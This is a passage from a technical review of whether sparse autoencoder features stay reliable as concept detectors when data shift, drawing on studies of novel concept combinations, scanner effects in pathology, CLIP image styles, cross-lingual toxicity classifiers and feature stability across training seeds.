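and the rule answers "yes" when the score is above one half. This never goes wrong on the source data, because concepts 1 and 3 are never present together. In the new combination, concept 3 lowers the score, and the rule misses half of the positives. All its errors are misses, which is the dangerous kind of error if concept 1 is a hazard.

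If we treat the rule as a feature that is zero unless the score exceeds one half, and the source data contain equal numbers of both pairs, the feature is active on 25% of inputs in both the source and target data. Its average value when active falls from 0.75 on the source data to 0.67 on the target data, which would be easy to dismiss, but its error rises from zero to 25%. Only someone who knew that half of the target inputs were positive could tell from the activity that something was wrong.

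The score still ranks the target inputs well before the threshold is applied, with an AUC of about 0.96. Setting scores below 0.5 to zero reduces the AUC to 0.75. When a feature's activity is in doubt, checking the encoder output before the threshold may therefore help.

Adding a layer of 256 units to the SAE's encoder did not solve the problem. The larger encoder recovered the concepts almost perfectly on familiar combinations but failed completely on the new one, because it assigned every input to a combination from the training data. This complicates the use of overlap as a criterion, since the target activity can look familiar precisely because the SAE has encoded a new combination as an old one.

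Sparse coding has no trained encoder that could make this mistake. Given an activation vector $y$ and a dictionary of directions $W$, it finds the concept values $h$ that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert y - Wh\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$$

The search repeatedly adjusts the values to reduce the reconstruction error and then shrinks small values to zero. It does not depend on which concepts used to occur together. It can also work with far fewer activation vector entries than a linear rule needs. The researchers estimate that recovering 100 active concepts out of a million takes about 920 entries with a nonlinear search and about 20,000 with a linear rule. An activation vector in a typical language model has about 4,000 entries.

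### Whether the encoder or the dictionary is at fault

The same researchers ran a larger test that closely resembles choosing one feature by its source AUC. It used 100 artificial concepts, ten of them active at a time, represented in activation vectors with 47 entries. Concept 1 appeared only with concepts from one half of the list in the training data, and only with concepts from the other half in the target data. Every concept had appeared in training, so only the combinations were new. The researchers picked the feature with the highest AUC on the familiar combinations and measured its AUC on the new ones. For SAE features, the results ranged from 0.5 to 0.85, whether the SAE had trained on a hundred examples or a hundred thousand.

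The researchers attribute the poor results to the SAEs' directions, because replacing the encoders with sparse coding barely helped. With or without the replacement, the average correlation between each true concept and its best-matching feature stayed between 0.15 and 0.4 for most SAEs. Sparse coding that had learned its own dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95.

This conclusion probably doesn't hold for every SAE. With 100 concepts, the TopK SAE's directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and sparse coding with those directions reached a correlation of about 0.87 on new combinations. But only about half of the features that the TopK encoder activated were correct, so the encoder seems to be the weaker part of this SAE. The paper's main text also reports no meaningful improvement from the replacement, while an appendix reports consistent gains that are largest on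 new combinations.

With 5,000 concepts, all the methods that had to learn a dictionary did badly. The TopK SAE activated the right number of features, but only 3% of them were correct. Sparse coding also learned poor directions at this scale.

The meaning of a comparison of activity depends on whether the encoder or the feature's direction is at fault. If the encoder is at fault, the direction may still be useful, and reading the activations differently could restore the detector. If the direction is wrong, the feature tracked a mixture of concepts even on the source data, so the same activity on the target data shows only that the mixture is about as common as before.

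The artificial data make the problem unusually clear, but how often it occurs in real text is unknown. The researchers also applied sparse coding to activations from Pythia-70m and Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma, sparse coding averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for a dense probe. But those tests used familiar data, and the researchers know of no public natural-text benchmark that withholds particular combinations of concepts.

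### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs and recognising the concept

When a feature is inactive on an unfamiliar input, the concept may be absent, or the feature may have missed it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* tests these possibilities separately. It treats a feature as the region of activation space that contains all the inputs on which the feature is active. Several features together define a smaller region in which all of them are active. A good detector's region should contain the inputs that have the concept and few others.

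To test whether the selected regions exclude activation vectors that lie outside the real data, the researchers generated artificial ones that resembled real vectors in length and in angle to the average vector. When artificial vectors made up 20% of the data, only 2.2% of them fell inside the regions for the photographs of Imagenette, and 0.6% inside those for a set of Yelp reviews.

However, when artificial vectors made up 80% of the data, the researchers' method chose regions that excluded them more strictly but made more errors on real photographs. The error on photographs rose from 0.041 to 0.066 with a ReLU SAE and from 0.019 to 0.049 with TopK. On the reviews, it barely changed, from 0.170 to 0.178. The artificial vectors may have been easy to reject because they pointed in random directions. Negatives that resemble the concept would be a harder test and are more likely to occur in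 practice.

For the opposite test, the researchers removed all photographs of one class, a fish called the tench, from the SAE's training data. They then used labelled photographs to look for features that could still detect tench.

| SAE | F1 with tench in training | F1 without tench in training |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| ReLU | 0.87 | 0.74 |

When the ReLU SAE was trained without tench, its best combination of features detected tench with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.61, so it produced few false positives but missed 39% of the tench. Detection of the other nine classes hardly changed. Combining features learned from other concepts can thus partly cover a concept absent from the training data. Tench was the easiest class for a linear classifier to separate, though, so this might work less well for other concepts. The researchers also used tench labels to choose the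 combination, so the result doesn't show that anyone could have picked it in advance.

These results make low activity on new data hard to interpret. An unlabelled comparison would show a drop in activity both for a feature that was correctly inactive on all the artificial vectors and for one that failed to activate on 39% of the tench.

In a TopK SAE, a feature may be silent only because other features outrank it, which one can check without labels by looking at its output before the TopK step. Outranking explained most of the misses by the general feature for words beginning with S in one such SAE for Gemma 2 2B. If a candidate feature goes silent on target text for this reason, its output before the TopK step may still be informative. If that output is no longer positive, this suggests that the feature itself has stopped responding or that the concept is absent.

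### Counting active features

Activity can also be compared across the whole dictionary instead of for one candidate feature. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) found in *At the Edge of Understanding* that unfamiliar inputs activate more SAE features than familiar ones. They trained a small GPT-2 model to read simple children's stories letter by letter. The stories had no typos, so typos would be entirely new to the model. They added typos to the stories and counted the different features active over each text. The count rose almost linearly with the share of misspelt words, and was nearly 30% higher with a typo in every word than for clean text.

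The same thing happened in a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, on exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. More typos meant more active features and lower accuracy. With typos in 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%.

Suresh and colleagues combine the activity with the reconstruction error in what they call an energy score:

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{R} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,\log\frac{1 - q_i}{q_i}$$

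Here $R$ is the SAE's median reconstruction error on its training data, and $q_i$ is the share of training inputs on which feature $i$ is active. A rare feature adds more to the score than a common one with the same value. The weight is about 4.6 for a feature active on 1% of the training data and zero for one active on half of it. A high score means that the SAE reconstructs the input badly, activates rare features on it, or both.

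The score appears to identify unfamiliar inputs well enough to be useful. When Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on text with typos, high-scoring examples reduced its final loss more than low-scoring ones.

But the method scores each input rather than each feature. Suresh and colleagues note that it does not depend on any individual feature being interpretable. The score for a given target text is the same for every candidate detector, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

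The count can also hide the failure of a particular candidate. The average number of active features is the sum of every feature's share of inputs on which it is active. If the average rises from 100 to 130 while one candidate's share falls from 20% to zero, that candidate lowers the average by only 0.2. A rise of 30 means that many features have changed their behaviour, but a given candidate may not be among them. A stable count does not rule out failure either, because a toy encoder can encode a new combination as if it were an old one without activating any extra features.

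The number of active features per input is not a useful signal for TopK SAEs, because it is fixed. Suresh and colleagues used only SAEs with an L1 penalty for this reason. In a TopK SAE, the warning sign about an input might instead be that the feature someone is relying on does not activate. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

A feature's own change in activity could make the warning specific to that feature, but interpreting the change would again require the conditional error, which is unknown. Typos avoid this problem because a misspelt sentence keeps its label. One could add typos to labelled source examples, measure which candidates lose AUC, and check whether the features whose activity changed most were also the ones that failed. This would answer the question only for typos, and testing whether the answer holds more widely would require other labelled domains.

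## Testing features for consistency across known domains

Labels from two or more domains supply part of what unlabelled text lacks. Suppose somebody has labelled examples from domains A and B and wants to use a feature in domain C. They can check whether the feature relates to the label in the same way in A and B, and prefer the features that do. In its strict form, this criterion is called invariance. It requires, for every value $a$ of feature $i$,

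$$P_A(\text{label} \mid f_i = a) = P_B(\text{label} \mid f_i = a)$$

The strict consistency test requires more than a good AUC, because a feature fails it if all the feature's values double in domain B, even though this doesn't change its AUC there. A looser score would be the feature's lowest AUC in any labelled domain.

Nobody seems to have scored individual SAE features for consistency across known domains and then checked the ranking on a new domain. The closest evidence comes from medical images.

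### Masking the features that reveal the scanner

Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, tried to predict from microscope images of prostate tissue whether a patient's cancer would return within five years of surgery. Such images also carry traces of the scanner and of how the laboratory prepared the tissue. The researchers had 8,141 tissue samples imaged on two scanners, which they call ScanA and ScanB. Because the images form aligned pairs of the same tissue, a difference in a feature within a pair comes from the scanner. Their method has three steps:

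1. A pretrained pathology model turns each patch of an image into 768 numbers. An SAE with 3,840 features, trained on patches from both scanners, encodes them, and the researchers average each feature over the image.
2. A linear classifier learns to tell from these averages which scanner produced the image. A positive weight counts towards ScanB and a negative one towards ScanA.
3. The researchers rank the features by these weights, set the top $k$ to zero, and train a linear relapse classifier on ScanA images only.

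The ranking uses no relapse labels, so it measures whether a feature changes with the scanner, but not whether the feature's relation to relapse changes.

The researchers compared three ranking rules (most positive weight, most negative weight and largest absolute weight) and masked between 2 and 3,500 features. On validation images, masking the features with the most positive weights gave the most consistent improvement. With 256 features masked this way, the AUC rose from 71.45% to 71.59% on ScanA and from 70.97% to 71.30% on ScanB. These gains are small, since repeated training runs differed by about 0.2 percentage points. Masking the features with the most negative weights gave no consistent benefit.

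The main test used four datasets that were not part of training. All four came from ScanA's scanner, so only the tissue or its preparation was new. The table gives the AUC in percent for the positive rule, with a linear classifier on the pathology model's original output as the baseline.

| Test images | Baseline | All SAE features | 256 masked | 3,500 masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScanA | 68.20 | 69.20 | 69.39 | 69.23 |
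| ScanB | 68.58 | 69.44 | 69.75 | 69.13 |
| Another region of the prostate | 65.38 | 65.53 | 65.83 | 67.74 |
| Thinner slices | 60.48 | 57.78 | 57.80 | 58.63 |
| Thicker slices | 58.17 | 58.40 | 58.44 | 59.62 |
| Much longer staining | 61.67 | 61.79 | 62.04 | 62.67 |
| Mean of the four unseen datasets | 61.42 | 60.87 | 61.03 | 62.16 |

With 3,500 features masked, the classifier beat the baseline on three of the four unseen datasets and by about 0.7 points on average. It did nearly two points worse on thinner slices, which suggests to Witte and colleagues that some shifts involve factors their ranking did not capture.

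But 3,500 was chosen using the unseen datasets. On the validation images, 256 worked best, and masking 256 puts the average on the unseen datasets 0.39 points below the baseline. A hospital with labels from only the two known scanners would have chosen 256 and done slightly worse than without an SAE.

The gain also may not depend on which features were masked. Masking 3,500 leaves a classifier with 340 inputs, and a smaller classifier might transfer better whichever inputs it keeps. Masking 3,500 random features would test this, but Witte and colleagues report random masking only for a different measure, the Domain Robustness Index. This index compares how many of an image's 20 nearest neighbours share its relapse label with how many share its domain, each relative to chance. Masking by scanner weight raised the index, while random masking changed it little until about 1,000 features were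 masked. Witte and colleagues interpret this as evidence that removing scanner information caused the improvement. I think this evidence is weak, because the index rises whenever scanner information falls, even if relapse prediction doesn't improve.

### Why a scanner-dependent feature can still be useful

The positive rule masks features in order from the most positive weight to the most negative. When it masks nearly everything, the 340 features left are those with the lowest weights, including the strongest indicators of ScanA. The unseen images all came from ScanA's scanner, which also produced training data. The classifier that did best on them had therefore kept many features tied to that scanner.

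The absolute rule keeps the features that are least predictive of the scanner, but these were the worst of the three sets at predicting relapse on both scanners. With 3,500 features masked and 340 left, the absolute rule scored 68.81 on ScanA's validation images and 68.73 on ScanB's, compared with 71.44 and 70.44 for the positive rule and 69.72 and 69.25 for the negative rule. One likely reason is that a feature that is almost always zero is useless for predicting either the scanner or relapse.

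An invented example shows the difference between the two properties. Half of the patients relapse, and each feature is normally distributed around the means shown, with a standard deviation of 1.

| Feature (invented) | Means on A (no relapse, relapse) | Means on B (no relapse, relapse) | AUC for telling the scanners apart | Relapse AUC on A | Relapse AUC on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 2, 4 | 5, 7 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
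| Reversed | 2, 4 | 4, 2 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Empty | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A scanner classifier would flag only the shifted feature and miss the reversed one, which is more dangerous. The shifted feature is worth keeping. In a linear relapse classifier, its shift adds the same amount to every score from scanner B, so the AUC on B does not change. Masking the feature removes signal, and the only benefit is that the threshold needs no adjustment.

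Real features are probably less clear-cut, but many in the pathology study may resemble the shifted feature. Witte and colleagues looked at the images that most strongly activated the scanner-revealing features. These mostly showed similar tissue regions on both scanners, though some features also responded to empty background. Features with large relapse weights tended to have small scanner weights, so the two kinds of information were partly separate. To find reversed features, Witte and colleagues would have had to compare each feature's relapse AUC on the two scanners. Their data allow this because both images in a pair belong to the same patient.

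### Passing every comparison and still failing

Even with labels from every known domain, the criterion's main weakness remains that those domains may all share the property that changes next. They may hardly differ at all. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) points out that bird photographs from Portugal and Spain may contain much the same mix of species.

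A small linear example from Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, makes the problem exact. Two variables cause the outcome $Y$, and two others are effects of it:

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + U_Y, \qquad X_3 = Y + U_3 + \mu_3, \qquad X_4 = Y + U_4 + \mu_4$$

The $U$ terms are independent noise with variance 1. $X_1$ and $X_2$ also have variance 1, and their means depend on the domain, as do $\mu_3$ and $\mu_4$. The two source domains differ only in the mean of $X_1$. In the target domain, $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ each receive an extra shift of size $t$.

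We then test which sets of variables predict $Y$ by the same rule in both sources. Every set that contains $X_1$ passes, including $X_1$ alone. $X_2$ alone fails, although it causes $Y$ just as much, because the average of $Y$ for a given $X_2$ changes with $X_1$. Invariant causal prediction, an established method, keeps only the variables that appear in every passing set, so it selects only $X_1$.

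In the source data, the best prediction from $X_1$ is $X_1$ plus the mean of $X_2$. In the target data, the mean of $X_2$ has moved by $t$, so the predictions are off by $t$ on average. The table gives the mean squared error for four of the sets that pass.

| Variables used | Source error | Target error | Target error if $t = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 2 | $2 + t^2$ | 11 |
| $X_1, X_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
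| $X_1, X_2, X_4$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| All four | 1/3 | $1/3 + t^2/9$ | 1.33 |

Only two of these four rules are invariant under any shift, and no amount of source data can show which two. The invariant rules are safer, but when $t$ is below about 1.2, the rule that uses all four variables has the lowest target error even though it is not invariant.

$X_1$ still ranks the target cases as well as before, so a new offset would correct its predictions. In a slightly modified example, where the variance of $X_2$ rises from 1 to 14 in the target domain, the ranking also gets worse, and the correlation between $X_1$ and $Y$ falls from 0.58 to 0.25. Testing on the source domains would not reveal this, because $X_2$ never changed across them.

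The pathology study has a similar structure. Its two source domains differ in scanner but share the same slice thickness, staining and sampled region, all of which differ in the target domains. Kostin and colleagues note that on realistic benchmarks, invariance methods often do worse than ordinary training on the pooled source data. They say this is because the invariant variables can rarely be identified from the source data, and may predict weakly even when found.

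Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of target-domain labels needed to choose reliably between two candidate rules grows as one over the gap between the rules' target errors, and that no method can do fundamentally better. Large failures therefore take few labels to detect. For anyone who can label even a few dozen target examples, comparing the rules on those examples may be more sensible than relying on any advance predictor.

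### Features shared across image styles

More varied domains ought to make the criterion more trustworthy. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) controlled this variety by training CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, on different mixtures of photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and Quickdraw images (crude line doodles). They then tested the models on object classes that they had held out in one style.

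Training on more styles improved recognition of sketches. A model trained almost entirely on photographs recognised 19.5% of the held-out sketches, while a model that had also seen every other style except sketches recognised 30.1%. Training on sketches of those same classes raised the figure to 44.3%.

To see what had changed inside the models, Kempf and colleagues trained SAEs on their image embeddings. For each class, they listed the most important features in each style and measured how much the lists for two styles overlapped. Training the models on the varied mixture instead of photographs raised the overlap by 7.1 percentage points for clip art and 4.1 for sketches. The models that shared more features across styles were therefore also better at recognizing an unseen style. But the comparison covers only two styles, and because it is between whole models, it doesn't show that shared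 features transfer better than others within one model, which is what someone choosing a feature needs to know.

Quickdraw, the doodle style, was the hard case. One model was trained on all the classes as photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings and sketches, but on only some of them as doodles. It recognised 50.7% of doodles from the classes it was trained on in that style, but only 1.7% from the rest. Training on a class in the five other styles, and on doodles of other classes, was therefore not enough for the model to recognise doodles of that class.

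Kempf and colleagues first suspected the captions, half of which named the style. When they removed the style from all the captions, the embeddings of doodles mixed with those of other images, but accuracy on the unseen classes fell further, to 0.7%. The earlier layers still processed doodles separately. For a given class, the most important neurons and their connections had a similarity of 0.218 between doodles and other styles, compared with 0.268 among the other styles. Checking only the final embeddings could therefore overstate how similarly the model processes different domains.

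The study also found that a badly chosen extra domain can reduce accuracy. Adding sketches of only some of the test's classes lowered accuracy on the remaining sketches from 30.1% to 28.1%, while adding sketches of unrelated objects raised it to 36.9%. Kempf and colleagues suspect that the model trained on sketches of only some classes learned that anything drawn as a sketch belongs to one of those classes. Feature tests could have a similar problem. If one known domain contains mostly positive examples, then in the pooled data a feature for that domain's style will look like a feature for the concept.

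### Toxicity across languages

Gallifant and colleagues used labeled data in five languages to train toxicity classifiers on SAE features in one language and test them in another. Classifiers trained on English scored 15–20% lower in F1 on Spanish, Russian and German than classifiers trained on each of those languages. The gap stayed about the same when they reduced the training data, so a shortage of examples was probably not the cause. Translating the non-English messages into English first did not help.

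The researchers also compared the full set of SAE features with the 10, 20 or 50 whose mean values differed most between toxic and harmless messages. The full set reached the highest scores, but its results varied more, partly because transfer from German to Chinese went badly. The smaller sets had a higher average across language pairs. The strongest features may also be more consistent, but the researchers compared groups of features, and they selected those features by fit to the training data rather than by agreement across languages.

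Gallifant and colleagues had labels in five languages, so they could have ranked features on four languages and tested the ranking on the fifth. They list robustness under domain shift among their limitations, saying it "needs further study". As future work, they propose training on one domain, such as news, testing on others, such as social media, and measuring whether the association between each feature and the label stays stable. Until somebody does this, they write, it is unclear whether the transfer they observed reflects "domain-agnostic structure or domain-specific correlations".

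### Predicting the effect of altered prompts

When no second domain is available, researchers can create one by altering labelled prompts. The rewordings in the answerability experiments were too mild to separate features that transfer from those that don't. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, 2026) used stronger alterations, including irrelevant context and formatting wrapped around the request, and tested whether the changes seen under some alterations recur under others.

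For each prompt, one method records how much every feature's value changes under several variants. It keeps the features with the largest average change, up to a fixed number, provided that the change recurs and mostly goes in the same direction. With five variants, for example, at least four must move the feature the same way. Across 27 SAEs from eight language models, the selected features moved in the expected direction on 95.2% of held-out variants, compared with 75.8% for random features from the same candidate pool.

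A second experiment looked at the consequences for a detector. Mei and Ma trained linear classifiers on SAE features of Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B to recognise unsafe prompts, then left the classifiers unchanged while altering the prompts. Between 4.2% and 9.5% of the decisions changed, depending on the model and the alteration. Let $y$ be +1 or −1 according to the true class, $w_i$ the classifier's weight on feature $i$, and $\bar\delta_i$ the average change in the feature's scaled value. The amount by which the feature reduces the classifier's margin, its distance on the correct side of the threshold, is

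$$e_i = -\,y\,w_i\,\bar\delta_i$$

A feature can change a lot without doing harm if its weight is small or the change pushes the score in the right direction. So the average size of the changes was only weakly correlated with the loss of margin on held-out variants.

Estimates that accounted for weight and direction transferred well to other variants of the same prompt. Mei and Ma computed the total loss of margin on five variants of each prompt and compared it with the loss on ten other variants. The correlation was 0.923 for Gemma and 0.896 for Llama. With only the selected features, usually about 20, the correlations were 0.737 and 0.793. The direction of change seen on the five variants correctly predicted whether each of these features would raise or lower the margin on the other ten about 97% of the time.

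Mei and Ma then tried to predict which prompts the classifier would get wrong on at least two of the ten held-out variants. The margin by itself, measured on the unaltered prompt, gave an AUC of 0.863 for Gemma and 0.901 for Llama. Subtracting the loss estimated from the selected features raised these to 0.935 and 0.958. The calculation needs each prompt's true label, which an alteration normally preserves, so it would work on altered source data but not on unlabelled text from elsewhere. It also ranks prompts rather than features. The features are chosen afresh for each prompt and type of alteration, so anyone wanting one score per feature would have to average over many prompts and test whether that average predicts anything.

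The held-out variants in this experiment were new instances of the same five operations. When Mei and Ma used features selected for a different type of alteration, the features accounted for 32.6% of the total effect in Gemma and 43.5% in Llama, compared with 43.0% and 56.2% for features selected for the matching type. The selection therefore partly transferred from one type of alteration to another. But both types altered the same prompts, which is a much smaller change than moving from one scanner to a different tissue preparation or from sketches to doodles.

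## Whether a feature reappears when the autoencoder is retrained

An SAE's training starts from random weights, so a different random seed produces a different dictionary of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs for Llama 3 8B that differed only in their seed. According to Lim and colleagues, only about 30% of the features were shared. Since a feature that appears in only some runs may be an accident of training, one that appears in every run more likely reflects something in the model and seems a safer choice for a detector. However, reappearing across seeds doesn't establish that a feature will transfer to new data.

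The 30% figure depends heavily on the setup. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in smaller models and smaller dictionaries, after longer training, and with fewer features active at a time. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with only 15 features on activations averaged over whole sentences of a model's reasoning. Across five runs, an average of 93.3% of the features in one run had a match in another. A high rate can therefore just mean that the dictionary is small, so comparing the rates of two SAEs is weak evidence of which has the better features. Someone choosing a detector needs a score for each feature within one dictionary.

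### Counting reappearances over 96 runs

Gerasimov and colleagues computed such a score by brute force. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 are active on any token. All the runs used the same billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. They took one run as the anchor and looked for each of its features in the other $N = 95$. If $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$ in the anchor, and $d_j^{(k)}$ that of feature $j$ in run $k$, the estimated probability of reappearance is

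$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(d_i,\, d_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

The bracketed term is 1 when run $k$ contains a close enough match and 0 otherwise. A cosine of 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees, is much higher than chance would produce. GPT-2's activation vectors have 768 entries, and in that many dimensions the closest of 16,384 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.14.

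Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95, which here means a match in at least 91 of the 95 runs, and unstable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at most 0.05, which means a match in at most four. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% unstable. Longer training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at around 8% after ten billion tokens.

Stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%. Setting random stable features to zero did far more damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions, than setting four times as many unstable ones to zero. The larger number of unstable features more than made up for their lower frequency.

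Stable and unstable features also have different descriptions. A typical unstable feature responds to words that begin with "Tor", and a typical stable one to "so as to" and similar constructions. The word "substring" occurs in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" occurs in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. The researchers gave GPT-5 100 descriptions labelled 0 or 1, without explaining the labels, and asked it to label 100 more. It got 88 right, where guessing would get about 50. The test included only features from the two extremes, so it was easier than ranking a whole dictionary. Still, reading a feature's description may provide much of the same information as checking whether the feature reappears.

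Choosing stable features may help with transfer. Several of the detectors described earlier made errors because of accidental cues, such as a final full stop or a question mark, and many unstable features respond to cues of this kind. But preferring stable features would probably not have ruled out the English living-room feature, which responds to a phrase, because features for phrases are common in the stable group.

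The criterion's clearest success is a control experiment in which Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Language models could still write descriptions of these features that scored well, but the share that reappeared after retraining fell sharply. Reappearance can therefore be used to detect when a model has no learned features to find, which description scores miss.

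It is a rather coarse ranking. The researchers repeated the measurement for several SAE designs on the same layer of GPT-2. "Hierarchical TopK" trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels.

| SAE design | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
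| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In the last row, about 8,550 features are tied at or near the maximum score. With JumpReLU autoencoders, the type in Gemma Scope, the number would be about 10,200. Reappearance can help rule out the lowest-scoring features, but most candidates that remain after a search on source labels would probably have similar scores, so choosing between them would require another criterion.

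### Different features in the same subspace

Unstable features are not necessarily noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the decoder directions of unstable features spread over fewer dimensions than those of stable ones. In sets of equal size, effective rank, which measures this spread, was 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions for unstable features and about 80% for stable ones. The main dimensions of one run's unstable features also fitted another run's unstable features nearly as well as they fitted the first run's, so unstable features from different runs lie in much the same subspace but point in different directions within it.

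Two training runs can represent the same plane with different features. Suppose one run learns three features in a plane, pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another learns three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can build any vector in the plane from non-negative feature values. But each feature is 60 degrees from the nearest one in the other run, a cosine of 0.5, so none of them counts as reappearing.

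The researchers tested this mechanism on artificial data with 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. They confined 20 of the directions to a single plane and left the other 80 unrestricted. SAEs found the unrestricted directions in nearly every run, while features for the 20 confined directions reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true directions poorly. This shows that the mechanism can cause instability, though the researchers acknowledge it doesn't show that the mechanism causes all the instability in GPT-2.

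This account gives a reason to expect some link between a feature's stability across runs and its transfer. A feature that points between two true directions responds to a mixture of two concepts. If the source data mostly contain one of them, the feature looks like a good detector for it, but it will misfire on target data where the other is common. If the account is right, a feature that recurs in every run is less likely to be such a mixture. But a concept that lies in one of these shared regions may have no stable feature, even though a dense probe or several features together could detect it. Discarding unstable features would then discard every candidate for that concept. Gerasimov and colleagues did not test either possibility on shifted data.

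### Predicting reappearance from a single run

Training 96 SAEs takes too much compute for most purposes. Lim and colleagues asked whether one run is enough to tell which of its features would recur. In their main experiment, they trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m, with 8,192 features each and 64 active at a time. They labelled a feature stable if both other runs contained a match at cosine 0.7 and unstable if neither did. They excluded features with a match in only one other run. They also excluded features active fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, because statistics from so few activations would be unreliable.

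They then computed six statistics for each remaining feature from its own run alone:

- activation frequency, the share of tokens on which the feature is active;
- mean activation, its average value when active;
- neighbour crowding, the average cosine between its decoder direction and the ten nearest directions in the same dictionary;
- reconstruction contribution, the increase in squared reconstruction error on the tokens where it is active if one sets it to zero;
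- the length of its encoder vector;
- its encoder bias.

The first two enter as logarithms. After rescaling each statistic to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which gives values $z_{i1}$ to $z_{i6}$, they fitted a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{feature } i \text{ is stable}) = \text{sigmoid}\left(b + \sum_{m=1}^{6} w_m z_{im}\right)$$

This predictor had an AUC of 0.869 on held-out features. Activation frequency alone, which earlier work had linked to reappearance, had an AUC of 0.610. The table shows the AUC of each statistic by itself and how much the AUC drops when the predictor uses only the other five.

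| Statistic | AUC alone | Loss if removed |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour crowding | 0.816 | 0.032 |
| Reconstruction contribution | 0.802 | 0.002 |
| Mean activation | 0.780 | 0.037 |
| Encoder length | 0.614 | 0.009 |
| Activation frequency | 0.610 | 0.000 |
| Encoder bias | 0.545 | 0.004 |

Neighbour crowding is the best single predictor of whether a feature recurs, with features in crowded regions recurring more often. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought every run would have to find an isolated direction but could settle on different directions in a crowded region.

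Unstable features occupy fewer dimensions than stable ones, but they can still each be far from their nearest neighbours because the space they share has between 450 and 500 dimensions in GPT-2. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions may hold important concepts that take up capacity in every run, while isolated features more often arise by chance from the starting weights.

They also checked whether the effect was an artefact. Crowding and the stability label both come from cosines between decoder directions, so a crowded feature might have a match only because many directions lie nearby. They rotated the other run's dictionary at random, which keeps its internal geometry but destroys any correspondence with the first run. No rotated pair reached a cosine of 0.7. When they instead labelled the best-matching features as stable, in the same proportion as before, crowding predicted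 those labels no better than chance (AUC 0.501).

The second check compared the features' activity, and the matches seem to be real counterparts. Matched features tended to be active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a median of at most 0.03. Agreement was highest in the most crowded tenth of the dictionary, at 0.95, and lower in the most isolated tenth, at 0.87.

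The trained predictor also worked on some other models. In the table, "old scale" means that the statistics were standardised with Pythia-70m's averages and spreads, and "new scale" means that they were standardised with the target model's. Computing the new scale requires no stability labels. The fourth column shows results for a predictor trained on the target model's own labels.

| Target model | Old scale | New scale | Own labels | Frequency alone |
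|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.848 | 0.846 | 0.852 | 0.571 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.816 | 0.819 | 0.831 | 0.556 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.414 | 0.772 | 0.823 | 0.494 |

On GPT-2 with the old scale, the predictor did worse than chance. Reconstruction contribution varies 142 times as much in GPT-2 as in Pythia-70m, so it outweighed the other five statistics. Rescaling restored most of the lost performance.

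Predictors transferred poorly between training budgets, and rescaling made the transfer worse. A predictor fitted after 50 million training tokens and applied after a billion had an AUC of 0.697 with the old scale and 0.630 with the new one. Only 15% of the labelled features were stable after 50 million tokens, compared with 76% after a billion, so the predictor had learned from a very different mix of stable and unstable features. Someone with a downloaded SAE and no labels could not tell from these results alone which scale to trust. Lim and colleagues tested only TopK SAEs, at one layer of each model.

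Crowding might predict that a feature will recur but also that it will transfer badly. Feature absorption moves the decoder columns of specific features, such as the one for "short", closer to the general feature and to one another, so a crowded neighbourhood could be a sign that the general feature has gaps. This is speculation, but the same six statistics would be enough to test it on any concept with labelled target data.

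### When two features count as the same

So far, "the same feature" has meant one with a similar decoder direction, but a detector relies on the encoder, which determines when a feature is active. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that, even in SAEs that reconstruct their inputs perfectly, two features can have identical decoder directions and never be active together, or have orthogonal decoder directions and always be active together.

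They measure agreement in activity as

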